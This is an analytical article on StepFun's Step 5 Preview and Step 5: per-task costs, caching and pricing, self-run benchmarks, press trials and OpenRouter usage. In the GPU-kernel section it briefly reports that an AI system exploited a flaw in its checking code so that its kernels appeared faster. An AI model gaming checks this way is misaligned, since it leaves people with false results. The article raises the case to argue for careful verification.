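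In the launch evaluation, Step 5 Preview wrote 160 million tokens, which cost about $432 at $2.70 per million. The other $486 or so paid for input. That would buy 486 million uncached tokens or 9.7 billion cached ones, so the actual number must be somewhere in between, depending on how much of the input was cached. If 95% was cached, for example, the model read about 5 billion tokens, or 31 for every token it wrote.

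Step 5 Preview generated 78% more tokens than the median model in its class, which generated 90 million. If it had generated the median amount, its output would have cost $189 less. Its input would also have cost less, since an agent sends much of its earlier output back to the model at later steps.

A model with the class's median output of 90 million tokens and median output price of $10.00 per million would have had an output bill of $900. Step 5 Preview's output price was 27% of the median, but its output bill was 48% of that $900. A model that generated 90 million tokens would have had a smaller output bill than Step 5 Preview at any price below $4.80 per million, even one well above Step 5 Preview's $2.70.

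### One eighth of the cost of Claude Opus 5

StepFun based its launch claim on Artificial Analysis' data at the time, which 智东西 reports as $0.71 per task for Step 5 Preview and $5.86 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 cost 8.3 times as much, so StepFun's rounded figure slightly understated the difference.

Some coverage was less careful about the difference between cost and price. The title of 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 发布，单次成本价格仅为 Claude Opus 5 的 1/8* (2026) puts the two words together, although the comparison is of cost per task, which depends on both the number of tokens used and the price per token.

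A bigger problem is that the figure counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Both models attempted the same tasks but completed different numbers of them. StepFun gives its model's score of 44 next to the claim, but neither the text of its announcement nor 智东西's article gives a score for Opus 5.

Even without that score, it is possible to limit how much the difference could matter on average. Step 5 Preview cost about 1.6 cents per task for each index point. If Opus 5 had scored a perfect 100, it would have cost 5.9 cents, still 3.6 times as much. No model was near 100. With a score of 53, as high as GPT-6 Astra's, Opus 5 would be about seven times as expensive per point. (An index point is not a completed task, so this is only a rough adjustment.)

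Success rates can differ much more on long jobs, and failed attempts cost more than tokens. Suppose the cheaper model completes 12% of the jobs a customer gives it and the more expensive one completes 54%, as in the earlier example of models that make a mistake on 10% or 3% of steps. The customer retries each job until it works:

| | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.71 | $5.86 |
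| Share of attempts that succeed | 12% | 54% |
| Token cost per completed job | $5.92 | $10.85 |
| Same, with $5 of checking per attempt | $47.58 | $20.11 |

On tokens alone, the cheaper model's advantage falls from a factor of eight to less than two. If someone also has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the cheaper model becomes more than twice as expensive as the other. These success rates are invented, and the real gap between Step 5 Preview and Opus 5 may be much smaller. But StepFun sells the model for long professional jobs, where a person's time usually costs far more than the tokens. Its claim is most useful to customers whose results a computer can check, or whose tasks are easy enough for both models.

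### Why the cost per task rose

By 26 October, Artificial Analysis put Step 5 Preview's cost per task at $1.03, 45% more than at launch. If Opus 5's cost had stayed the same, StepFun's figure of one eighth of that cost would have risen to a little more than one sixth.

The tests were not the cause. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows two revisions between launch and late October, which changed only the AI judges and the calculation of Elo ratings. Neither affects how many tokens a model uses. The history lists no rerun of the model, whose score was still 44.

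The price of cached input did change, and the launch bill gives an idea of how much this mattered. Output made up 47% of that bill. If it also made up 47% of the cost per task, then $0.33 of the original $0.71 was output and $0.38 was input. The effect of doubling the cached price then depends on the cache hit rate, which is the share of input that the system recognizes:

| Cache hit rate | Cost per task after the price change |
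|---|---|
| 78%, as in the blended price | $0.77 |
| 90% | $0.83 |
| 95% | $0.89 |
| 97% | $0.94 |
| 99% | $1.02 |

The price change therefore explains almost all of the increase if the hit rate was about 99%, but only part of it if the rate was lower. A 99% rate is possible for long agentic tasks (it was 98% in the 100-step example), but it would be high for an index that also includes thousands of separate questions.

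A change in the hit rate could explain the rest. Artificial Analysis calculates costs using regular measurements of how often the provider's cache works, not the hit rate from the original test run. The latest measurements on the October page are from 26 September, six days after launch. If these replaced a higher rate, the cost would have gone up without any new test. For example, a fall from 97% to 95% together with the price change would give $1.03. The published figures show that the cached price rose, but not that the hit rate fell.

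The later rise to $2.35 instead came from a change in the index. Artificial Analysis published that figure on version 5, whose new programming and research tasks use more tokens. The blended price was still $0.54, so the difference between $0.71 and $2.35 doesn't mean the model became three times as expensive to use.

### The Pareto frontier

StepFun also claimed to have pushed the Pareto frontier of score and cost outward. A model is on this frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

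On 21 September, 市象 reported that Artificial Analysis placed Step 5 Preview on the frontier of Intelligence Index score and cost per task. This supports StepFun's claim, since any new model that no existing model matches or beats on both measures extends the frontier. But a place on the frontier shows only that no other model beats this one outright, which doesn't make it the best choice for most customers. The highest-scoring model is on the frontier whatever it costs, and the cheapest is on it however badly it scores, with ties decided by the other measure.

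Neither StepFun nor 市象 names the models next to Step 5 Preview on the frontier. Kimi K3 was not on the frontier after 21 September, because Step 5 Preview overtook its score that day and 市象 put Kimi K3's cost per task clearly higher. A day earlier, Kimi K3's small lead in score would have kept Step 5 Preview from dominating it. The gap in score was within the index's margin of error, so the cost advantage was the more convincing part of the result.

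By late November, Step 5 Preview was no longer on the frontier of score and token price, because five of the seven open-weights models that scored above it also had a lower blended price. Those five may not all cost less per task, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at a third of Step 5 Preview's price, would have to use about three times as many tokens in the same mix to cost as much.

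Other companies were also cutting the cost of reaching a given score. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost per task.

On 1 December, StepFun said the finished Step 5 scored 40, against the Preview's 29, and cost 36% less per task (EconoTimes, *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens*, 2026).

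### Other hosts and subscriptions

There is little sign that competition between hosts has made Step 5 Preview cheaper. MapleHill Labs' *Featherless API Pricing* (2026) shows that one host, Featherless, offered the model on 16 October, the day after StepFun released the weights. Featherless charged the same list prices as StepFun, $1.00 and $2.70, but used the 4-bit version and limited the context window to 262,000 tokens, about a quarter of what StepFun offered.

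In December, Together AI's *StepFun Step 5 API* (2026) also listed the finished Step 5 at $1.00 and $2.70. The licence terms for large hosts may help explain why hosts don't undercut StepFun.

The cheapest way to use the model heavily may be StepFun's own subscription, which has included Step 5 Preview since early October. TokenPlans reports that the Flash Max plan cost $99 a month for 40 billion credits until 24 November, when StepFun changed it to $59 for 20 billion. The new plan gives 16% fewer credits per dollar. TokenPlans also reports that about 7 million credits equal one dollar. If this refers to API prices, the $59 plan covers up to about $2,860 of use a month, and a customer who used it all would pay around 2% of the list price.

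## StepFun's own tests of long tasks, coding and finance

StepFun's launch tests are good evidence that Step 5 Preview can keep making progress on one problem for most of a day. The evidence that it does this as well as Claude Opus 5 is weaker, because the comparison is based on a 3% difference in speed and a tie on 30 mathematics problems. StepFun also reports strong results in coding and finance, many of them on its own benchmarks.

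| Test | Result StepFun reports | What an outsider would need to repeat it, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | 508 TFLOPS, against 493 for Claude Opus 5 | An H100 GPU, StepFun's instructions and its checks |
| Post-training | From 53.3% to 60%, level with Claude Opus 5 | StepFun's annotator and the data behind it |
| StepCodeBench | A high success rate across many kinds of task | StepFun's tasks and grading |
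| DeepSWE v1.1 | Possibly 67.7 | The tasks, and the settings StepFun gives |
| FinStepBench (three tests) | Close to Claude Opus 5 | StepFun's tasks and grading |
| FrontierFinance, ALE-CLI, DRACO | Behind only GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | The tasks, and settings StepFun does not give |

### A day spent on a GPU kernel

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Kernels suit a test of long tasks because their speed is easy to measure and they can nearly always be improved. According to StepFun's launch announcement, Step 5 Preview had 24 hours and one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, to write a kernel for MLA, DeepSeek's kind of attention.

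The model started from a written description. It wrote a version, ran it, measured its speed and decided what to change. When a version worked but was slower, the model dropped it and went back to the fastest one so far. After about 22 hours it reached 508 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second). StepFun reports 493 TFLOPS for Claude Opus 5.

The kernel had to handle one request of 8,192 tokens, with 64 attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. If it compares every token with every other, it performs about 8.8 trillion operations, which would take 17.3 milliseconds at StepFun's speed and 17.8 at Opus 5's.

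Step 5 Preview's 22-hour run is more impressive than its half-millisecond result, because the model was apparently still finding improvements near the end. An agent that loses track of what it has tried will repeat failed ideas or build on a broken version.

The lead over Opus 5 could easily be luck. StepFun gives one figure for each model and mentions no repeat runs. If the final speed typically varied by about 5% from run to run, a standard deviation of 25 TFLOPS, two equally good models would finish at least 15 TFLOPS apart about two times in three. StepFun also describes the set-up only for its own model, and developers usually know best how to get good work out of their own models. A tie with Opus 5 would still be a good result for a model that cost about one eighth as much per task at launch.

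The announcement doesn't explain how StepFun checked the kernel's answers. This matters because engineers usually calculate TFLOPS by dividing the number of operations a task should need by the time the kernel takes, so a kernel that skips some of the work looks faster. In February 2025, for example, the Japanese company Sakana AI had to correct the speed-ups it had announced for AI-written kernels, because its system had exploited a flaw in the checking code. StepFun's result of 508 TFLOPS isn't suspicious in itself, since it is only about half of the H100's theoretical maximum for 16-bit arithmetic.

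StepFun doesn't compare the models with human engineers. DeepSeek's published MLA kernel, FlashMLA, reaches up to 660 TFLOPS on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in this kind of arithmetic. DeepSeek measured a different workload, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that both models' kernels could have been faster. FlashMLA's code has been public since early 2025, so both models may have learned from it in training, even though Step 5 Preview started this job without any code.

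This is probably the easiest of StepFun's own tests for outsiders to approximate. They can rent an H100 for a day, use the dimensions StepFun gives and write their own instructions and checks. Ten runs with each model would give much stronger evidence of which model is better than StepFun's single figures do.

### Two more mathematics problems

In the second experiment, Step 5 Preview had 24 hours to improve a base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. The goal was to raise the Qwen model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

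Step 5 Preview could call an annotator, a service for labelling training data that StepFun had connected to its production data. Step 5 Preview decided how to use the annotator and how to change the training data, checked the effect on the smaller model and tried again. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60%. StepFun says Step 5 Preview matched Claude Opus 5's result with fewer annotator tokens.

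The 2024 AIME had two papers of 15 problems each. A day of work raised the number of correct answers from 16 out of 30 (53.3%) to 18 (60%).

StepFun doesn't say how many times the smaller model attempted each problem, but it probably scored each one once, or very few times. Both scores match a whole number of problems out of 30. If StepFun had averaged 64 attempts per problem, as Alibaba did when it tested Qwen3, the scores could have been almost any percentage, and the chance of both matching a whole number of problems would have been roughly one in a thousand.

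With so few answers, a gain of two problems is weak evidence of improvement. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they solve some problems on one attempt and fail them on the next. Suppose the smaller model always solves 11 of the 30 problems, never solves 9 and has an even chance on the other 10. It would average 16 correct answers, and if it were tested twice, its second score would be at least two problems higher about a quarter of the time.

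The agent could have made this worse if it tested each new version on the AIME problems and kept the best, because it would tend to pick versions that scored well by luck. With ten versions no better than the original, the best would get at least 18 right about 85% of the time. StepFun calls the 30 problems the "official test set", which suggests that the agent may have practised on other problems and saved these for the end. If so, this objection would mostly disappear.

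Test problems could also have leaked into the training data. The 2024 AIME problems and their solutions have been online since early 2024, more than a year before Alibaba released Qwen3. If Qwen3 was trained on them, both scores would be too high, but the gain might still be real. A leak through the annotator or the production data would be more serious, because the smaller model could then have solved the two extra problems from memory. StepFun doesn't mention removing AIME problems from that data.

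Sixty percent is also not especially high for this model. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored about 80% on the same problems when it reasoned at length before answering. This doesn't make the agent's work poor, because Alibaba had far more than one day and presumably far more computing power. But there was room for a larger gain, which would have been easier to distinguish from luck.

The tie with Opus 5 has the same weakness. Scores can only move in steps of 3.3 points, so two agents of somewhat different ability could easily get the same score. The saving in annotator tokens may be real, but it excludes the tokens each agent used for its own work.

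Outsiders can download the Qwen3 model and the AIME problems, but they can't repeat the experiment without StepFun's annotator. The experiment would be more convincing if it used problems from the 2026 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen3, and averaged many attempts at each problem.

### Coding

StepFun built StepCodeBench to test a wide range of programming work. It covers 9 types of task, 20 areas of application, 33 programming languages and 553 code repositories, each holding the files of one software project. StepFun says it based the design on industry needs, real users' requests and records of how experts work. The company describes Step 5 Preview's overall success rate and its stability across kinds of work as outstanding.

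The breadth is useful because a model can be good at fixing bugs in Python and poor at setting up a project in a less common language. But if each of the 553 repositories supplies one task, the 33 languages have only about 17 tasks each on average. A 50% success rate on 17 tasks has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points on all 553 tasks. StepCodeBench can therefore measure overall success fairly well, but it can show that a model is unstable across languages only if the differences are large.

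With its own benchmark, StepFun can test what its customers ask for and compare each new version of its model with the last. If it keeps the tasks private, other companies can't train on them.

StepFun's own benchmark is much less useful for ranking its model against others. StepFun knows the tasks, and the user requests and expert records that shaped them may resemble its training data. Its engineers may also have spent months fixing the weaknesses the benchmark revealed. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work. These problems can arise without any dishonesty. 每日经济新闻's list of what StepFun released with the weights includes no test sets.

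StepFun gives more detail about its settings for DeepSWE v1.1, another software-engineering benchmark. It used SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. It set the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95, so the model picked each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it had computed, after excluding the least likely tokens. StepFun doesn't say whether the score is an average of several runs.

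金融界's *上海阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰基座模型，该模型跻身AA综合智能指数全球开源模型前三* (2026) gives a software-engineering score of 67.7 but doesn't name the test, which may be DeepSWE. An AI system wrote the article from third-party data, so the score needs a better source.

In another StepFun demonstration, someone asked the model in ordinary language to turn an ESP32-S3, a cheap programmable circuit board, into a keyboard for AI-assisted programming, with Bluetooth keys and voice input. The model read the documentation, wrote the code and tested it on the board. It communicated with the board through a serial port, used a camera, took screenshots of the device and simulated mouse movements. When something failed, it used the error messages to revise the code. It worked this way for more than three hours.

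This test was harder than writing code alone because a real device had to respond. But StepFun chose to show this one success, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar attempts failed.

### Finance

StepFun divides the work of researching a company into three internal tests, which it calls FinStepBench:

- **LiveSearch** tests whether the model can find and verify current financial information as the question changes.
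- **CorporateValuation** tests whether it can turn financial data and reasonable assumptions into a consistent forecast, and then into a valuation that someone else can reproduce.
- **DeepResearch** tests the whole process, from gathering evidence to a finished report.

Work like that in the second test is hard to grade. A simple way to value a company is to divide next year's cash flow by the difference between the return investors require and the cash flow's expected growth rate. With a cash flow of $100 million, a required return of 10% and growth of 3%, the company is worth about $1.43 billion. With growth of 5%, it is worth $2 billion. Both valuations are consistent and reproducible, but the second is 40% higher. A grader can easily check the arithmetic, but deciding whether 5% was a reasonable assumption takes judgement, and StepFun chose who or what would make it.

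LiveSearch's answers depend on current information, so a model tested in December works from different facts and web pages than one tested in September. Even StepFun couldn't repeat the test exactly unless it had saved copies of the pages.

To address doubts about its own tests, StepFun added an outside one, FrontierFinance. It has 220 questions written by experts and 11,543 grading criteria, and covers six kinds of investment work. StepFun says that FrontierFinance's detailed criteria complement the internal tests by assessing the same abilities in a different way.

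That is about 52 criteria per question. Such detailed grading gives a model credit for a partly correct answer, so it can separate models that would all fail an all-or-nothing test. But a serious mistake may barely lower the score. If the criteria count equally, an analyst's report that gets the company's debt wrong but meets the other 51 criteria would score 98%.

The large number of criteria also makes the test look more precise than it is. A model that misunderstands a question will miss many of its criteria at once, so the margin of error depends more on the number of questions, 220, than on the number of criteria. If scores on individual questions typically differ from the average by 20 points, the overall score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way.

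爱范儿 reports, citing StepFun's results, that the model came close to Claude Opus 5 on all four finance tests. This is more believable than a victory would have been, because a company has an incentive to present its own benchmarks favourably, and on three of the tests StepFun apparently didn't claim to have beaten its main rival. The results don't measure how often an investment firm would have to correct the model's reports, which probably matters more to the firm than the gap to Opus 5.

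### Second place on three benchmarks

StepFun highlights three benchmarks: FrontierFinance; ALE-CLI, the command-line part of Agents' Last Exam; and DRACO, which tests in-depth research in several fields. StepFun says Step 5 Preview was second only to GPT-6 Astra "or" Claude Opus 5 on these, and ahead of the other open models it compared. 智东西 names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the models that Step 5 Preview beat.

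The "or" is ambiguous. Step 5 Preview may have come second on every benchmark, which would mean it beat either GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 each time, provided StepFun tested both. Or both models may have beaten it on some benchmarks, putting it third on those. Coming second on all of them would be a notable achievement for a model with 27 billion active parameters.

StepFun picked these three benchmarks from a larger set of results, so they probably make its model look stronger than it is on average. On launch day, the model was slightly behind Kimi K3 on the independent Intelligence Index. That doesn't contradict StepFun's results, and a buyer who wants a model for financial research or command-line work might reasonably give more weight to the three benchmarks.

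For GDPval-AA v2, the test of office tasks, StepFun used the results that Artificial Analysis had published by 19 September rather than running the test itself, which makes this part of the comparison easier to trust.

### What journalists found

爱范儿's APPSO team published a hands-on test of Step 5 Preview on launch day, using the model through WorkBuddy, a Tencent agent application. The team first asked for a browser version of gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and the model also supplied a computer opponent. The team then asked for more complicated scenes, including dozens of hot-air balloons over Cappadocia with adjustable sunlight and wind, and Niagara Falls with mist, rainbows, boats and changing seasons.

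The office tasks are closer to what StepFun sells the model for:

- The model wrote a proposal for a small folding phone, drawing on customer complaints, the apps available for the outer screen and repair costs.
- It planned a seven-day trip to Guangzhou and Foshan within a budget, for a strict vegetarian with limited stamina.
- It cleaned up a messy sales spreadsheet, found the regions and product types where unprofitable orders were concentrated, and drew a chart of monthly sales.

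爱范儿 was impressed by nearly everything. It noted that a model can easily forget a restriction over a long itinerary, and that Step 5 Preview did not. But it gave no scores, didn't report how many attempts each result took, and didn't describe checking the phone proposal's facts or recalculating the spreadsheet. A plausible mistake there, such as a sales total that omits one region, would be harder to see than balloons that fly the wrong way.

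The team compared Step 5 Preview with other models on one task, building an imitation of the Mac operating system in a web page. It found Step 5 Preview's version clearly more complete than those it had earlier asked DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to build. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash later scored higher than Step 5 Preview on the Intelligence Index, so this result may reflect skill at web design more than general ability.

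The test also leaves out how long the model took on most of the jobs. 爱范儿 paid more attention to time in December, when it tested the finished Step 5. Its article *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026) opens with a complaint about flagship models that think for tens of minutes while the bill grows.

雷峰网 gave the model one longer task at the end of September, which was to make a small 3D game in which a mushroom-headed character jumps between six floating platforms, collects five energy balls and reaches a beacon. The model had to build the character and platforms in Blender, a 3D design program, and then turn them into a web game with a timer, a restart button and automatic tests. The model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

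In the finished game, a player could move, jump, collect the balls and finish, although some of the graphics and controls were rough. The model made corrections without starting over, and the journalists wrote no code and didn't operate Blender themselves.

They did, however, divide the job into four stages: the character, the platforms, the export from Blender and the web game. 雷峰网 writes that the work began to advance steadily after this division, which suggests that it had not done so before. This is probably the most informative detail in any of the press trials, because StepFun promotes the model for long unsupervised work, and here people planned the stages, which is a large part of such a job. StepFun's kernel test lasted much longer, but the model had only one number to improve and didn't need a plan with several different parts.

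每日经济新闻 was more cautious than either publication, writing in its launch-day headline that, leaderboards aside, using the model in real settings would still take a lot of effort. StepFun's tests and the press trials do little to address this concern, because they don't measure how much of the model's work a company could use without redoing it.

The closest StepFun comes to giving a task success rate is a survey result reported by 雷峰网. About 70% of the evaluators, who included experts from inside and outside the company, thought Step 5 Preview could complete coding tasks of medium to high complexity on its own. This figure doesn't measure how many tasks the model completed, and an evaluator could reasonably hold that opinion of a model that fails one task in three.

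## Use by developers and the finished Step 5

In mid-October 2026, Step 5 Preview was briefly the second most used model on the marketplace OpenRouter, but its use fell sharply within days. The ranking shows that developers found the model worth trying, though it is weak evidence of quality. The finished Step 5, released on 1 December, is clearly better. It scored 40, compared with 29 for the preview, and generated about half as many tokens per task.

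### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 500 models from over 80 providers through a single API, according to Contrary Research. Its *LLM Rankings* ranks models by the number of tokens they process through this API. The ranking therefore leaves out customers who buy from StepFun directly, use the model inside another company's app or run the weights themselves. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) described one week's total of 172 trillion tokens as use "worldwide", but that figure covers only OpenRouter.

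Step 5 Preview arrived there on 8 October, 18 days after its launch. Two days later, the headline of 东方财富网's *阶跃最新基座模型登上OpenRouter全球第一 10月15日开源* (2026) put it first in the world on OpenRouter. It was first on the site's "Trending" list, but second on the daily ranking. Its weekly rank depends on which seven days one counts:

| Period | Tokens | Rank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 8.84 trillion | Fourth | Chu |
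| Seven days to 15 October | 18.8 trillion | Second | 智东西 |
| 12–18 October | 11.5 trillion | Third | 宋 (2026), in *最新全球AI大模型每周Token调用榜出炉* |

The model was available for only four days of the week of 5–11 October, while 智东西's figure covers its first seven days. The daily figures in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which include all of StepFun's models, also add up to 18.8 trillion for 8–14 October, about a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic.

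### From tokens to quality

The 100-step job in the earlier example used about 25 million tokens, nearly all of them text that the agent had sent before. A total of 18.8 trillion tokens could be about 740,000 jobs of that size, or 4.7 billion short questions of 4,000 tokens each, including the answers.

Step 5 Preview's traffic was probably closer to the long jobs. In early October, OpenRouter's page for the model listed OpenClaw as the public app that had sent it the most tokens. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs commands, browses the web and manages files and email, had sent 107 billion tokens, 11 times as many as the next app.

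A model can also rank higher by being inefficient. A model that needs 100 steps for a job another does in 50 processes about four times as many tokens, because it takes twice as many steps and rereads a longer record at each one. Step 5 Preview's wordiness would have helped its rank in the same way.

Developers also send a lot of work to models that are good enough rather than the best. In the week of 12–18 October, the lighter GLM 5.3 Flash processed 12.2 trillion tokens, compared with 5.19 trillion for the full GLM 5.3. A week earlier, the highest-ranked American model was GPT-6 Luna, not OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, according to 张's *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四* (2026). In September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models led in volume "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities".

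Other causes have even less to do with quality. 张 suggests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the ranking partly because DeepSeek had redirected all requests for an older model to it. New models also attract people who just want to try them. Space Bunny Alpha, a model that no developer had claimed, reached first place and then fell to tenth in the week Step 5 Preview arrived.

Step 5 Preview appears to have got no higher than second in OpenRouter's weekly ranking. StepFun's much weaker Step 3.5 Flash had already led that ranking, 界面新闻 reported in March.

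### Free offers, and the fall in use

StepFun at one point advertised Step 3.5 Flash as free on OpenRouter, which may have helped the model. There is no sign of a similar offer for Step 5 Preview. When it arrived, OpenRouter listed it at StepFun's full price, with StepFun as the only provider. Tencent offered a free two-week trial, but in its own WorkBuddy app. An app on OpenRouter could still have paid for its users' tokens, which the ranking wouldn't show.

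Vantage estimates that StepFun's models brought in about $19 million on OpenRouter in those first seven days, roughly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue. This is almost certainly too high, because it works out to about $1 per million tokens, the price of fresh input, as if the discount on cached input hardly applied. With the same mix of tokens as the 100-step job, the total would have been about $1.5 million.

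Use then collapsed. StepFun's models processed 3.74 trillion tokens on 14 October, 1.32 trillion on the 15th and 0.18 trillion on the 16th. On each of the next three days they processed less than 0.003 trillion.

On 19 October, 宋 reported that Step 5 Preview had risen to third place, with 30% more tokens than the week before. This was correct but misleading, because the model had been available for only four days of the earlier week, and about 87% of the later week's tokens came in its first three days. Vantage's daily figures for the later week add up to almost exactly 宋's total, so the collapse in use after those three days was not just a gap in Vantage's data.

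Vantage gives no cause. A service interruption, a capacity limit or the loss of one very large customer would explain the drop better than developers losing interest, because use would then probably have fallen more gradually and would not have recovered within a week. The rise in the price of cached input, which probably came around this time, may help explain why use stayed lower afterwards, but not why it almost stopped.

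From 1 to 18 November, use averaged 1.1 trillion tokens a day, about a third of its level from 9 to 14 October. The November figure is better evidence of the model's value than the October peak, because customers were still using the model after the novelty had worn off and when cached input cost more.

Use fell again on 19 November, to about half a trillion tokens a day or less. Vantage shows almost none on 25 and 27 November but nearly half a trillion on the 26th, so the two low figures may be errors. In the week to 22 November, StepFun's models processed about 4.4 trillion tokens, or 2% of the 210 trillion that Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives for the whole platform.

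### What changed in the finished model

"Preview" can mean a smaller or limited version of a product. Here it meant a full-sized model whose training StepFun had not finished.

| | Step 5 Preview | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | 600 billion and 27 billion | About the same |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input types | Text and images | Text, images and video |
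| List price per million tokens | $1.00 input, $2.70 output | The same |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 29 | 40 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | 1421 Elo | 1479 Elo |
| Cost per task | $2.35 | About $1.50 |
| Weights | Available | Promised, without a date |

(The preview's 29 is its score on the harder tests that replaced those behind its 44. Step 5's cost per task is the preview's $2.35 less the 36% that StepFun reports.)

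The gain in office work was small. A lead of 58 Elo means the judges should prefer Step 5's work about 58% of the time. If Artificial Analysis still converts ratings into points the same way, the lead adds less than half a point to the index score. Token use changed more, falling by 47% per task on this test, according to the StepFun announcement that 爱范儿 published.

Programming probably contributed more. StepFun says that Step 5's score on FrontierCode 2.0 more than doubled. If the preview scored 10%, for example, doubling that would add 1.5 points to the index. Step 5 also scored 44.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work, but the announcement doesn't include the preview's score. Much of the 11-point gain must have come from tests on which StepFun doesn't compare the two models.

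### Three measures of efficiency

StepFun reports that Step 5 generated 38% fewer tokens than the preview over the whole evaluation and 53% fewer per task, and that it cost 36% less per task. All three figures can be true because they measure different things.

The 38% compares total output across all the tests, so every token counts equally. The 53% compares average output per task. In its launch listing, Artificial Analysis weights these averages the same way as the cost per task, so a few long tasks can count for much more than they do in the total.

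Suppose an index consists of 100 long tasks and 2,000 short questions, and gives each group half the weight. These invented figures reproduce both of StepFun's percentages:

| | Preview | Step 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per long task | 100,000 | 45,000 | −55% |
| Output tokens per short question | 5,000 | 4,000 | −20% |
| Total output tokens | 20 million | 12.5 million | −38% |
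| Weighted average per task | 52,500 | 24,500 | −53% |

The gap between 38% and 53% therefore suggests that Step 5 saves most on long tasks, which is where StepFun's customers need it.

Cost fell less than output because customers also pay for input. At launch, output made up about 47% of the preview's bill. If output made up the same share of its cost per task on the new tests, writing 53% fewer tokens would have lowered that cost by 25%. For the total to fall by 36%, the cost of input would also have had to fall by about a fifth, which is plausible for an agent that writes less.

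These percentages compare Step 5 only with StepFun's earlier model, as Faisal points out, and the preview was unusually wordy. StepFun also claims that Step 5 is the best Chinese model on token use, but it compared the models at their highest reasoning settings. A rival on a lower setting might use fewer tokens and still score as well.

### First among models of known size

StepFun claims first place only among tested models "known" to have fewer than a trillion parameters. 第一财经 kept the qualifier in its report but dropped it from the headline, which called Step 5 first in the world among models below a trillion parameters.

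The difference matters because some closed models' sizes are secret, so the headline's version could be true but outsiders can't check it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher than Step 5, but outsiders don't know whether it belongs in the comparison. A closed model with 500 billion parameters could also beat Step 5 without affecting StepFun's claim, as long as its developer never published its size.

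The only source for Step 5's size is StepFun's announcement, and outsiders can't count the model's parameters until they can download it. The announced figure is probably reliable, since the preview's published weights matched the size StepFun had given for them.

A ranking by size is still useful for choosing an open model that fits a particular server. But people who run their own models can't use Step 5 until StepFun releases the weights.

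### The weights, and what happens to the preview

StepFun plans to release Step 5's weights but has given no date, according to Faisal. Customers have less to plan around than they did with the preview, when StepFun named a date and kept to it. The launch announcement that 爱范儿 published doesn't mention the weights.

Step 5 was available on many more services from the first day, including OpenRouter, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and the programming tool TRAE. It has the same list price as the preview, so API customers have little reason to stay with the older model, except to avoid retesting a system that already works.

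StepFun does not appear to have said how long it will keep offering the preview through its API. It could withdraw the preview or redirect requests to Step 5, much as 张 describes DeepSeek doing with its older model. A redirect would give most customers better results for less money, but software they had tested only with the preview could behave differently.
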